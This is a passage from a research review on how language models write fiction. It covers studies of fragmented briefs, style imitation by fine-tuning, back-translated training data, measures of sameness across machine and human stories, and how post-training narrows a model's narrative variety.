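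One brief is for a story about a maintenance worker on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. Later requirements make her an android with a broken memory chip and end the story in a hidden room full of sleeping children. A model that receives all the requirements at once can prepare for the children from the first line, but if they are introduced in the last message, it has to fit them into a story it has already drafted several times.

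The models met 85 per cent of the requirements when they had the whole brief and 74 per cent when it came in pieces. Structure and coherence fell from 3.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Singh and colleagues combine the two measures as

creative integrity = A × (S − 1) / 4

where A is the share of requirements met and S is the structure score. By this measure, the models kept 71 per cent of their performance on average, ranging from 88 per cent for Gemma 4 12B to 45 per cent for Granite 4 H Tiny.

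Forgotten requirements don't explain all of the loss. In the 180 pairs where both versions met the same share of requirements, the story from the complete brief still scored about a quarter of a point higher for structure. Three human raters who read 50 of the pairs also found the stories from complete briefs more coherent and better crafted.

Originality was an exception to this pattern. The automated judges rated it slightly higher when instructions came in pieces, while the human raters tended to rate it lower, though their result was not clear. The automated judges' average was about 2.5 out of 5 in both conditions, so a detailed brief did not guarantee an original story.

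The models were small, and larger ones may revise better. People would probably also write a worse story if they heard about the ending last, though nobody tested that. After working out a brief over a long chat, it may be worth pasting the full brief into a new chat.

### Twenty excerpts or the complete works

Chakrabarty and colleagues' study tests both remedies, starting with a very detailed prompt. For each of 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson, the prompt contained 20 excerpts from across the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what happens in one further passage. The task was to write that passage in the author's style, in at most 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes (postgraduate degrees in creative writing) received this prompt. The writers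 had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt.

For 30 of the living authors, the researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, keeping the order of the sentences. In each training example, the prompt was an instruction to write an excerpt with that content in the author's style, and the answer was the author's own text. The researchers excluded the test passages from the training data.

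The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which, and the writers never judged their own work. They chose which excerpt was better written and which came closer to the author's style. For the style question, readers also saw the original.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than they are. If readers choose the machine's excerpt with probability p, then the odds ratio here is

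[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16, for instance, corresponds to choosing the machine about 74 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage for each odds ratio.

| Share of choices for the machine | Prompted, style | Prompted, quality | Fine-tuned, style | Fine-tuned, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

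With prompting alone, the trained writers rejected the machine's excerpts nearly three times out of four. The prompt supplied the content, a style guide and twenty examples of the style, so a lack of detail in the prompt can't explain the result. After fine-tuning, the same writers preferred the machine's excerpts, though on quality their preference was modest, with an uncertainty range of about 52 to 63 per cent. General readers already liked the prompted excerpts well enough and liked the fine-tuned ones more.

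I think this is the best evidence that the default style comes from training and isn't a fixed limit of the model. GPT-4o also wrote the story of Sam and the stuffed lion. Klinge and colleagues called kitsch an almost necessary consequence of how developers train models, yet some further training was enough to make GPT-4o's prose acceptable to people who had disliked it. The median cost was $81 per author, including generating the text. However, nobody asked these readers about kitsch, and they may have preferred well-made imitations that Kulka would still call kitsch.

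The human writers imitated another author from twenty excerpts, while the fine-tuned model had trained on all of that author's books. Losing under those conditions doesn't show that they would write worse stories of their own. The fine-tuned results also come from only 30 machine excerpts, one per author, each compared with three human ones.

The reversal seems to have happened partly because fine-tuning removed the signs of machine writing. Pangram, a program that detects machine text, recognised 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers liked an excerpt less the higher Pangram scored its likelihood of being machine-written. The density of clichés accounted for 16 per cent of that connection, and three measured features together accounted for 25 per cent. The study didn't directly measure what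 else put the writers off.

Dhillon gives a more general explanation in an interview with UMSI News, *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026). A prompted model guesses at a voice and fills the gaps with over-explained emotions and stock metaphors, whereas fine-tuning teaches it the author's own rhythms and word choices. Fine-tuning worked less well for some authors, and Dhillon names Tony Tulathimutte as one whose style was still hard for the model to match. Dhillon attributes this partly to Tulathimutte having written fewer books, but the study found no connection between the amount of an author's text and readers' preferences across the 30 authors. Dhillon also suggests that crude humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone are hard to reproduce without making them tamer, which seems a more likely explanation.

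How much credit the model deserves is a more pressing question here than in the content experiment, because the events came from the author's passage and the voice from the author's books. A fine-tuned model may also recall text from those books. GPT-4o contributed a considerable ability to combine events and voice, but the result doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model could think of something worth writing about.

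It isn't evidence about whole books either. The study gives $25,000 as the usual fee for a 100,000-word manuscript, but the $81 pays for raw text in short pieces. Somebody would still have to join and edit the pieces, and Dhillon expects plot, pacing and consistency over a whole book to be harder for models than voice.

### Training on instructions inferred from finished texts

The fine-tuning in that study used instruction back-translation, which pairs each finished text with a request inferred from it to make a training example. Projects that use this method differ on what should count as the answer.

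*HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the humanities and social sciences, including literature. A model first filters and cleans up web documents. A model then writes an instruction for each document, covering its genre, length, main points, structure and narrative voice, and adds a persona for the request. Much as in making a matched pair, a model next answers the instruction without seeing the document. If the answer's content differs too much from the document's, the instruction and document are discarded. This removes bad instructions, but it may also remove documents that are hard to reproduce because they say something surprising.

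The model writes the final answer as a new text based on both the instruction and the document. Peng and colleagues decided against using the documents themselves as answers because the documents had lower quality scores, were very unlike what a model would write, and were hard to predict for a model trained on them.

A small base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 32 out of 100 on writing tests before this training and 60 after it. The developer's assistant version of the same model scored 65. The detailed instructions alone produced most of the gain, raising the score to 57, and the check and the rewritten answers added about three points. A plainer version of back-translation, without the personas and detailed requirements, produced a score of only 21.

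Chakrabarty and colleagues used human text as the answer in training and got prose that trained writers preferred, whereas Peng and colleagues found human text unsuitable. The two studies used different material, and a web page is seldom as well written as a novel by Han Kang. They also used different judges. Language models marked most of the writing tests for *HSS-Synth*, and they tend to favour machine prose. Text unlike what a model would write seems a bad training example for a reliable assistant, but it may be exactly what is needed to get rid of the default style.

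*StoryAlign* uses back-translation to train a reward model. The method infers one premise for two human stories and counts the story with more readers as the better answer. This produces about 6,000 of the roughly 100,000 training pairs. Another 40,000 or so come from altering or continuing human stories. A language model picked the winner in most of the rest, so the "human preferences" in the training data are often a language model's judgments. The reward model still chose the best of four stories 75 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4o.

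The project also found that existing reward models did worse when the best story was human-written and the others were machine-written. If developers use such models in post-training, they may be unintentionally rewarding the default style. Training a reward model directly on comparisons between human and machine stories didn't solve this, because it learned to tell them apart too quickly and then judged badly, presumably by relying on surface signs. The retrained reward model in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* may well have the same weakness.

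### Extracting how a story is told

Lei, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Direct Generation*, try to recover some of what a premise leaves out about how an author tells a story. They use more than 50,000 scenes from the scripts of over 200 Chinese television series. For each scene, a model reconstructs the brief a screenwriter might have had, consisting of an outline, the story so far and character profiles. It then rereads the script and extracts directions for pacing, the characters' emotional arcs, the action, and when to reveal information to the audience.

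A strong model uses the brief and the directions to write the scene as prose, which becomes the training answer. The model in training is given only the brief. It has to write the directions before the prose, so it makes its own decisions about pacing and disclosure. A separate model then turns the prose into a script.

More than 20 professional screenwriters marked 32 test scenes on a 12-point scale. The system averaged 8.06, which is rated good on that scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6.95 and Claude Sonnet 4 got 6.69 from prompts with the same information, while the original human scripts got 9.75. Without the directions, the system averaged 7.08, so planning how to tell the scene added about a point. Skipping the prose stage and writing the script in one step lowered the score by almost three points, to 5.13, even with the directions.

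The human scripts had an advantage because the briefs came from them. The comparison with the two prompted models is fairer, though the system had trained on similar scripts and those models hadn't.

Lei and colleagues also tried converting the real scripts into prose and using that as the answer. This scored 7.14, almost a point less. The prose contained props and minor characters that the brief didn't mention, so the model learned to add details unrelated to its instructions. The same could happen to any model trained on full stories paired with short premises, because the stories contain so much that the premises don't ask for. Adding such details is a fault in a television scene with a fixed outline, but a model writing a story from a bare topic has to invent most of the content.

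The prose also had to show feelings through things a camera can film. Lei and colleagues' example replaces "He was consumed by regret" with a man who stares at a cracked photograph, his jaw tight, and slowly closes his eyes. The new version is easier to act, but the cracked photograph is about as familiar as the phrase it replaces, so a model can learn to show rather than tell and still write in clichés.

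### Models of late 2026

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest may need less help. The limited evidence suggests that they still have a default style. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and asked frontier models to name the company behind each text. They often could, although open-weight models were harder to identify. In their explanations, the frontier models associated Google's Gemini with clichés and invented quotations. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models that did the guessing, could often name human authors too, so a recognisable style isn't a fault in itself. A company's style is a problem because it appears in the stories of everyone who uses its models.

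Researchers are still testing whether changes in training help. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models write more creatively after training that reduces their tendency to please the user. This fits the idea that preference training is partly to blame. The judges were again language models, and one was trained to predict which of two stories would get more votes on Reddit, so higher scores could reflect greater popular appeal as easily as greater originality.

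Public rankings don't show how much the newest models depend on the prompt. lechmazur's *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4* gives every model ten elements that the story must include, among them a character, an object, a setting, a motivation and a tone. A high score therefore shows that a model can write a story from a detailed prompt. To find out whether it still needs that detail, researchers would have to give a current model both 30-word and 180-word prompts for the same stories, and this time give the 30-word prompts to the writing students as well.

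## Whether stories from different premises come out alike

A default style is easier to notice across a hundred stories than in one. People who complain that machine stories are all alike may mean different things. One model may write much the same story each time it is given the same premise, or different models may write much the same story from that premise. Stories from unrelated premises, such as a drunken father and a haunted lighthouse, may also share a shape, for example by ending with somebody quietly coming to terms with a loss. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a framework for research on varied output, distinguishes repetition within a model from agreement between models and lists recurring plot elements as a further problem.

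Each complaint about sameness needs its own comparison with human writing. People repeat themselves too, so the fair comparison for ten stories by one model on a premise is ten stories by one person on that premise. For stories by different models on the same premise, the fair comparison is stories by different people who all received that premise. For model-written stories that share a shape across unrelated premises, it is people's stories on unrelated premises. Much of the dispute about sameness arises because studies use other comparisons or none.

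### How alike is too alike

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) makes the best-known claim that different models give similar answers. In its main example, 25 models each answered the request "Write a metaphor involving time" fifty times. The paper describes the answers as two clusters, one in which time is a river and one in which it is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked this on 2,150 answers from the original researchers and 750 new ones from more recent models. In the original answers, 90 per cent used the river and only 3 per cent used weaving. In the new ones, the figures were about 81 and 14 per cent. One metaphor therefore dominates, with a long tail of rare ones, such as time as a pickpocket or a glacier. The answers still offer little variety, but Schaeffer and colleagues think the tail matters because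 it shows that models can produce alternatives, which a better prompt might bring out. However, much of the tail comes from five models that often listed several metaphors in one answer. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85 per cent used the river. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

Their more important objection is that the baseline is too low. *Artificial Hivemind* converts each answer into a vector, as Wilkens did with novels, and treats a similarity above 0.8 as convergence. Its baseline is the similarity between answers to different prompts, which has a median of about 0.11. One such pair is a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that, whoever wrote them.

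Schaeffer and colleagues propose a baseline made of pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceed 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of same-prompt pairs in the original study. Much of the measured sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but the original rate is still two to three times the new baseline. The real excess could be larger, because models also wrote the baseline answers. If they all phrase metaphors in a similar way, the baseline already includes that sameness.

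People might choose the river nearly as often as models do, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Answers from people would settle the question. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants, but did not use the results because they suspected that most participants had used a language model.

They also tested whether prompts can increase variety, by telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most models would say and do something else. Under the strongest of these prompts, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be sorted by idea. The effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance.

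A story requires many more decisions than a metaphor or a short answer, so models have more chances both to differ and to make the same choice.

### Ten models and 44 Reddit prompts

Unlike the metaphor studies, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) includes human stories written from the same prompts as the models' stories. It uses 44 prompts from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words. Every human story had at least 100 upvotes, and the two writers for each prompt posted within fifteen minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have borrowed from the other. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt.

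Judges read three stories written from the same prompt and decided which of two was closer to the third in theme, events and outcome. They were told to ignore names, setting and style. Two people judged each of 100 sets and agreed 86 per cent of the time. When the third story was by a model and the other two were by a different model and a person, the judges chose the model's story 91 per cent of the time. This is a fair test of whether different models write similar stories, because the two model stories in each set came from separate models.

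For a larger comparison, GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and a program measured how similar the summaries were. The results matched the human judges' decisions 82 per cent of the time. The table shows results from 53,240 comparisons. If authorship made no difference, every figure would be 50 per cent.

| Story to match | Candidate | How often the candidate came out closer |
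|---|---|---|
| By one of the seven larger models | The same model's other story | Mostly 80–90% |
| By a model | A person's story | 9–17% |
| By a person | The other person's story | 31% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the program usually rated a model's story as closer to a person's story than another person's story was. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that models write something like the average story for a prompt. Suppose two human stories lie at 0 and 10 on a line and the model's lies at 5. The model's story is 5 from each human story, while the human stories are 10 apart. A model's stories can therefore be fairly similar to every person's while varying much less than people's stories do as a group.

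Reddit users also choose which prompts to answer, presumably because an idea has occurred to them, whereas the models had to answer all 44. A person who has thought of a clever twist moves further from the obvious reading than a model that follows the prompt closely. Some of the difference may therefore arise because the people chose their prompts and the models did not. The models' stories would be no less alike, but people who had to answer every prompt might also write stories that are more alike.

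The effect was strongest for the most capable models. Among stories by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and people, GPT-5 judged the second human story closer to the first only 7 per cent of the time. Among stories by three small OLMo models and people, the figure was 50 per cent. The small models' stories differed from human stories about as much as human stories differed from one another. The OLMo checkpoint with the least post-training was also the least repetitive.

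Thennal D K and Hatzel then tried to make the stories more varied. In the most direct attempt, the models took turns, and each received all the earlier stories for the prompt, including those by other models, with instructions to write one as different from them as possible. The models repeated themselves somewhat less, but their stories remained much closer to one another than to the human ones.

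The researchers also changed the temperature, T, which controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. Software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 noticeably helped only the OLMo checkpoint with the least post-training. Changing top-p, a cut-off similar to top-k, had no consistent effect.

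The researchers tested temperatures only up to 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Only a higher temperature would make unlikely words more likely than the model does by itself. They showed that removing the usual restrictions on sampling is not enough, but they did not test what a temperature of 1.3, for example, would do besides making the text less coherent.

### What StoryScope measured

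Russell and colleagues studied the shape of stories on a much larger scale. They took 10,272 short stories from published anthologies and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a premise for each. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every premise, apart from a handful of refusals. Including the originals, the collection has about 61,600 stories, averaging some 4,750 words.

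The researchers compared the stories on narrative features, which are coded choices about how a story is told. GPT-5.1 first filled in a form for each of 600 stories from 100 premises, recording details such as characters, causes and the order of telling. It then compared the forms and proposed multiple-choice questions to distinguish the writers, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme. After the researchers merged duplicates, 304 questions remained, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. On a sample of twelve stories, its answers agreed with those of two human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

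A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, then used the answers to tell human stories from machine ones. Russell and colleagues left out 47 features that depend on style. With the other 257, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2 per cent on premises it had not seen in training.

F1 combines precision and recall. For human stories, precision is the share of stories labelled human that are human, and recall is the share of human stories that are labelled human.

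F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for human and machine stories, here about 0.89 and 0.98. The average matters because machine stories outnumber human ones five to one. A classifier that called everything machine-written would be right 83 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.45 because its F1 for human stories would be zero.

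A program trained on the raw words detects machine text better than one that uses narrative features, scoring 99.9 per cent, but rewording hardly affects the narrative features. When Gemini rewrote clichés and overwrought phrases in 278 of its own stories, the narrative-feature classifier's score on them fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 per cent. Matching the human and machine stories for length made no difference.

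The table shows some of the choices that differ most. The machine figures are averages over the five models.

| Choice | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Characters' feelings appear mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| The story mainly names feelings outright | 29% | 8% |
| Smell is prominent | 57% | 82% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
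| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices decide the outcome | 46% | 69% |
| The conflict ends in inner understanding | 27% | 47% |
| The story names other works or authors | 47% | 24% |
| The protagonist is morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |

The story of Sam and the stuffed lion fits several rows, including the one for endings, since only Sam's attitude changes at the end. Machine stories show feelings rather than name them, for example by describing a tight chest and cold sweat instead of saying that a character is afraid. Oddly, the same stories explain their themes, which goes against the advice to show rather than tell.

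Some of these choices could also be considered matters of style. The largest gap in the table is in whether fear appears as a word or as cold sweat, which concerns sentences as much as narrative. Differences in time order, which Russell and colleagues emphasise, are smaller. On a scale from 1 to 5, human stories averaged 2.40 for jumps in time and machine stories 2.12. A classifier that used only the features for time order reached 62 per cent, the lowest result for any of the nine groups of features. Russell and colleagues also report that people break the fourth wall 67 per cent of the time and models 39 per cent, but their list of features gives these numbers as average scores of 0.67 and 0.39 on a scale.

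The models also differ from one another. GPT-5.4 uses gossip to move the plot in 64 per cent of its stories, events escalate less in Claude's stories than in any other writer's, and 88 per cent of Gemini's settings are bleak and oppressive. The classifier identified the writer correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. It most often confused models with each other, especially Gemini and DeepSeek.

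### Rarity

Stories can be recognisable without being alike, so Russell and colleagues also measured how unusual each story is. They represented each story by the answers to the narrative questions about it, and averaged its distance to the 25 nearest stories in the collection. A story's rarity is the proportion of the collection with a smaller average distance. Human stories had a mean rarity of 0.71, and machine stories 0.49. Among the six stories for each premise, the human one was the rarest 58 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. The researchers use rarity as a stand-in for originality, partly with copyright law in mind.

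These scores also depend on the makeup of the collection, which contains five machine stories for every human one. If human stories differ systematically from machine stories, they will count as rare because they are unlike most of the collection, even if they are no more varied among themselves than machine stories are. Part of the gap between 0.71 and 0.49 therefore again reflects the difference between the two groups.

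Another of the paper's measures avoids this problem. Human stories lay an average of 33.2 units from the average human story, while each model's stories lay about 27.4 units from that model's own average, so the human stories were about a fifth more spread out. But each machine set came from a single model, while the human stories came from many authors. One author's collected stories would be a better comparison for a single model, and they would probably be less spread out than stories by many authors.

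Human and machine stories overlap a great deal, although the paper describes a "tight cluster" of models. In the same units, the average human story and the average model story are only 6.6 apart, much less than the typical distance between a story and the average of its own group. The classifier succeeds by adding up many small differences. Models also write unusual stories. The rarest 1 per cent of the test stories includes 42 by people and 41 by models, although there were five times as many machine stories as human ones.

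GPT-5.1 also proposed the questions to tell the writers apart, so the list favours choices on which people and models differ and may leave out many on which they do not. The list reliably shows that differences exist, but it is less suited to measuring their size across all the choices a writer makes.

### The human story came first

Each prompt in the study by Russell and colleagues was taken from a human story, and only the five models wrote stories in response to it, although the paper describes the human author as having done so too. This difference between the human and machine stories affects nearly every comparison in the study.

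A premise of up to 120 words can hardly include the subplots of a 5,000-word story. Gemini reduced each story to one line of action, and the models kept to that in the stories they wrote. Subplots are absent from 79 per cent of the machine stories and 57 per cent of the human ones, but it is impossible to tell how many the models would have added if the premises had mentioned any. Morally doubtful protagonists and references to other works may have been lost in the same way.

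As with *Animal Farm*, a premise may also state what a story only implies, and Gemini had instructions to convey each story's "essence / theme / style". The prompt based on the Temperance Brennan story includes the question of how an investigation challenges her detachment, "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". This tells the writer what the story means and that it ends with a change of mind, so the result would very likely score higher for an explicit theme and an inner resolution.

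Gemini also wrote all the premises, following one set of instructions. Any pattern in how it summarises carries over into the stories of all five writers, which makes those stories look more alike and less like the human ones.

Human writers given the same 10,272 premises might therefore write more explicit, tidier stories than the originals. Giving even a hundred of the premises to people would measure the difference. Without that test, the 93.2 per cent figure shows that stories written from extracted premises differ from the originals, but the models' habits are only one possible reason.

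Some rows of the table are harder to explain this way. Premises seldom mention smells, and they rarely specify whether to name fear or show it through a tightening chest. The models must have supplied most of these details themselves, and they did so in over 80 per cent of stories. The features that premises specify least are the best evidence that models carry habits from one premise to the next.

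### An index of agreement between models

Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, used the same machine stories to ask how far models agree on a premise once its broad subject is taken into account. The study leaves out the human stories because they are sources rather than answers. It compares two models' stories from one premise with their stories from different but similar premises, using 213 of the narrative features. The Residual Convergence Index is

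RCI = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

D_same is the average distance between two models' stories from the same premise. D_matched is the average distance between one model's story from that premise and the other model's stories from the three most similar premises. The index is 0 if sharing the exact premise makes no difference, and 0.4 if it reduces the distance by 40 per cent.

Here is an invented example with four features and one similar premise. For features with separate categories, the distance is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ. For a scale from 1 to 5, it is the difference between the answers divided by 4. For lists, it is the share of all listed items that the stories do not have in common.

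| Feature | Claude, premise A | GPT, premise A | Distance | GPT, similar premise B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | third person | third person | 0 | first person | 1 |
| Single climax | yes | yes | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Jumps in time (1–5) | 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Relationships | family, rivals | family | 0.5 | family, rivals | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.1875 | | 0.3125 |

RCI = (0.3125 − 0.1875) / 0.3125 = 0.40

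The index was 0.409 for the actual stories, which came from 10,248 premises. It was highest for perspective, at 0.526, and lowest for time order, at 0.326. All ten pairs of models had positive values.

The index of 0.409 can't be called high or low without a human baseline. Any premise that constrains a story would produce a positive index. If premise A names one narrator and premise B names another, stories from A will share a narrator with each other but not with stories from B. Five people writing from the same premises would also produce a positive index, but nobody has measured whether it would be 0.2 or 0.5.

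Sedaghat Payam tried to remove the premise's influence with a mask. A program compared the wording of each premise with the wording of each feature and excluded the closest 1 per cent of pairs. This removed about two of the 213 features per premise and lowered the index to 0.406. A stricter mask removed about eleven and lowered it to 0.402. In a check of 420 pairs, the mask matched Sedaghat Payam's own judgment on 82 per cent of them, but on only 62 per cent of those near the cut-off.

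The check offers some support for the mask, since Sedaghat Payam found no case in which a premise strongly constrained a feature that shared little wording with it. But a premise can influence a choice without mentioning it. "A detective investigates two burned bodies" contains no reference to withholding information, yet almost any writer would withhold the culprit's name until late in the story. A mask that compares wording will miss this influence, so the small drop from 0.409 to 0.406 is weak evidence that the models agree for reasons other than the premise.

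The premises counted as similar were often not very similar. Of the 120 pairs Sedaghat Payam examined, only two set nearly the same requirements for a story, and another nineteen overlapped substantially. When the study used only the closest other premise and progressively raised the similarity required, the index fell.

| Minimum similarity of the closest premise | Premises left | RCI |
|---|---|---|
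| None | 10,248 | 0.397 |
| 0.65 | 6,048 | 0.389 |
| 0.70 | 2,223 | 0.352 |
| 0.75 | 690 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | 383 | 0.174 |

The fall would happen whether or not the premise largely determined the story. If the closest premise were identical, the two distances would measure the same thing and the index would be about 0, however alike the models were.

The index can't detect habits that models apply to every premise. If all five models ended every story with a flicker of hope, the endings would match whether or not the premises did, and would add nothing to either distance. Models that wrote nearly the same story whatever the premise would have an index close to 0. In a smaller test with 40 premises, the stories from five pairs of premises matched perfectly on both features for time order. These were the clearest examples of stories from different premises coming out alike, but the study had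 to drop them from the average for time order because the index divides by D_matched, which was 0.

In the smaller test, Sedaghat Payam also recoded 14 of StoryScope's features in 400 stories, starting from labels that a language model had suggested. On the same stories and features, the index was 0.380 with the original codes and 0.187 with the new ones. The average distance between stories from one premise was 0.138 with the original codes and 0.320 with the new ones, so the original codes made the models look much more alike. The two sets of codes matched in 86 per cent of cases on the grammatical person of the narrator, but in only 29 per cent on how far the protagonist takes the initiative. One person's recoding doesn't show which set is right, but it suggests that StoryScope's figures are more reliable for plain facts about a story than for matters of interpretation.

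Sedaghat Payam presents the index as a measure of agreement relative to the chosen comparison, not necessarily a trait of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point about metaphors.

### Stories from unrelated premises

Thennal D K and Hatzel come closer to testing whether unrelated premises lead to similar stories. In an additional experiment, they repeated their three-way comparison with a different Reddit prompt for each story. The human stories were still answers to prompts, so the problem with StoryScope's sources doesn't arise. GPT-5 judged whether a person's story or a machine story was closer to another machine story, and chose the person's in at most 32 per cent of cases. If the models shared no habits, the figure should be about 50 per cent.

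The gap was smaller than for stories written from one prompt, as expected, because the shared prompt accounted for part of the similarity among those stories. GPT-5 was also told to consider tone, pacing and point of view, so the result may reflect a shared style as well as shared plots. This is still probably the clearest evidence that machine stories share something that human stories on the forum do not.

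One proposed explanation is that models rely on fixed plot templates. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Chinese web fiction. The researchers adapt the work of Vladimir Propp, who divided Russian folk tales into recurring plot functions, such as a prohibition and its violation. Their list of 34 functions includes the "golden finger", a sudden gift of power that is common in web novels. They argue that models write repetitive stories because the models don't understand these functions. In their test, the best models correctly identified 36 per cent of the functions in passages by two human authors. But the test used only ten functions, and it measured labelling, which many novelists who vary their plots would also do badly.

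Settings provide more concrete evidence. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) gave four models the first sentence and genre of 1,000 English and 1,000 German works of fiction, mostly novels and novellas. Each model wrote a four-chapter story for each work, making 8,000 stories in all. The prompts used a human-written sentence instead of an extracted premise, so no model had summarised the plot or stated the theme beforehand.

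A classifier then sorted every sentence by how it presents space. In "action space", characters move about and use things. In "perceived space", they sense their surroundings, which creates a mood. The other categories cover things seen from a fixed position, plain description, and sentences without any setting. The classifier agreed with human labels on machine-written text 78 per cent of the time.

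In one of the opening sentences, from Amanda M. Douglas's *The Girls at Mount Morris* (1914), Lilian Boyd enters a small, shabby room. In Douglas's continuation, Lilian's mother is sewing at a table and Lilian puts down a five-dollar bill, so readers learn within a few sentences that the family needs money. GPT 4.1 instead describes the room, starting with "A stuffy scent, reminiscent of dust and distant rain", and then Lilian closes the door and looks around at the furniture.

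Perceived space made up about 19 per cent of the first fifteen sentences of the human texts in both languages. In GPT 4.1's stories it made up 47 per cent in English and 38 per cent in German, and the other three models also exceeded the human level. The models' emphasis on atmosphere continued through the later chapters. The researchers' checks included rewording the prompts and searching for passages copied from the original books.

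However, the English human texts date from 1800 to 1920 and the German ones from 1780 to 1940, while the models write more like modern authors. The models' English sentences averaged between 11 and 17 words, compared with 25 in the human texts. Each sentence receives one label, so a long sentence in which someone crosses a room and notices the damp counts once, but a modern writer might split it into two. Some of the gap could therefore be due to when the texts were written rather than whether a person or a model wrote them. Comparing the models' texts with recent novels would show how much.

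StoryScope's anthologies contain old stories as well as much later ones, and in that study the models again used smell and other bodily sensations far more than people did. The two studies used different models, ways of starting a story and coding methods, but both found that machine stories tend to begin with, or dwell on, how a place feels, whatever the story is about.

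## How training narrows the writing, and what widens it again

Stories written by language models share habits even when their premises have little in common, so at least some of those habits probably come from training. A few developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage a habit appears.

### Four stages of one model

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four checkpoints of OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The first is the base model, the second was also trained on instruction examples, the third then on preferences, and the fourth then with rewards for answers that a program can check.

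These models continued human stories rather than writing from a premise. Li and colleagues took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off after 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its sentences, had every checkpoint write five continuations from each point, and compared these with the author's own. A model given half a story already has characters, a tone and most of a plot, so Li and colleagues expect more narrowing when a model writes freely, but they didn't test that.

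Their first measure is how evenly a text moves between subjects. A program turns each sentence into a vector, and the distance from one sentence to the next is a topic jump. The coefficient of variation (CV) is

CV = standard deviation of the jumps / mean of the jumps

Suppose a passage has jumps of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4. The mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the CV is 0.18. A passage with jumps of 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 has the same mean but a CV of 0.07, because its jumps are more even.

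The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories. The emotion columns show the share of sentences that a classifier put in each group, and the last column shows how much style varies between continuations.

| Continuation by | Topic-jump CV | Surprise, curiosity | Conflict | Neutral | Spread of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors | 0.105 | 21% | 20% | 29% | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 33% | 47% | 13% | 6.03 |
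| + instruction examples | 0.089 | 26% | 11% | 35% | 0.84 |
| + preferences | 0.081 | 14% | 8% | 43% | 0.49 |
| + checkable rewards | 0.081 | 13% | 8% | 45% | 0.52 |

The final model's stories move more regularly than the authors' but not more slowly, since their jumps are slightly larger on average. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation, the authors' CV fell by 0.023 and the final model's by only 0.005, which left the two almost equal. Most of the difference therefore comes from sentence order. Authors stay with one thing for a while and then break off, for instance by skipping ahead in time, which the trained model seldom does.

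### Calmer and more uniform

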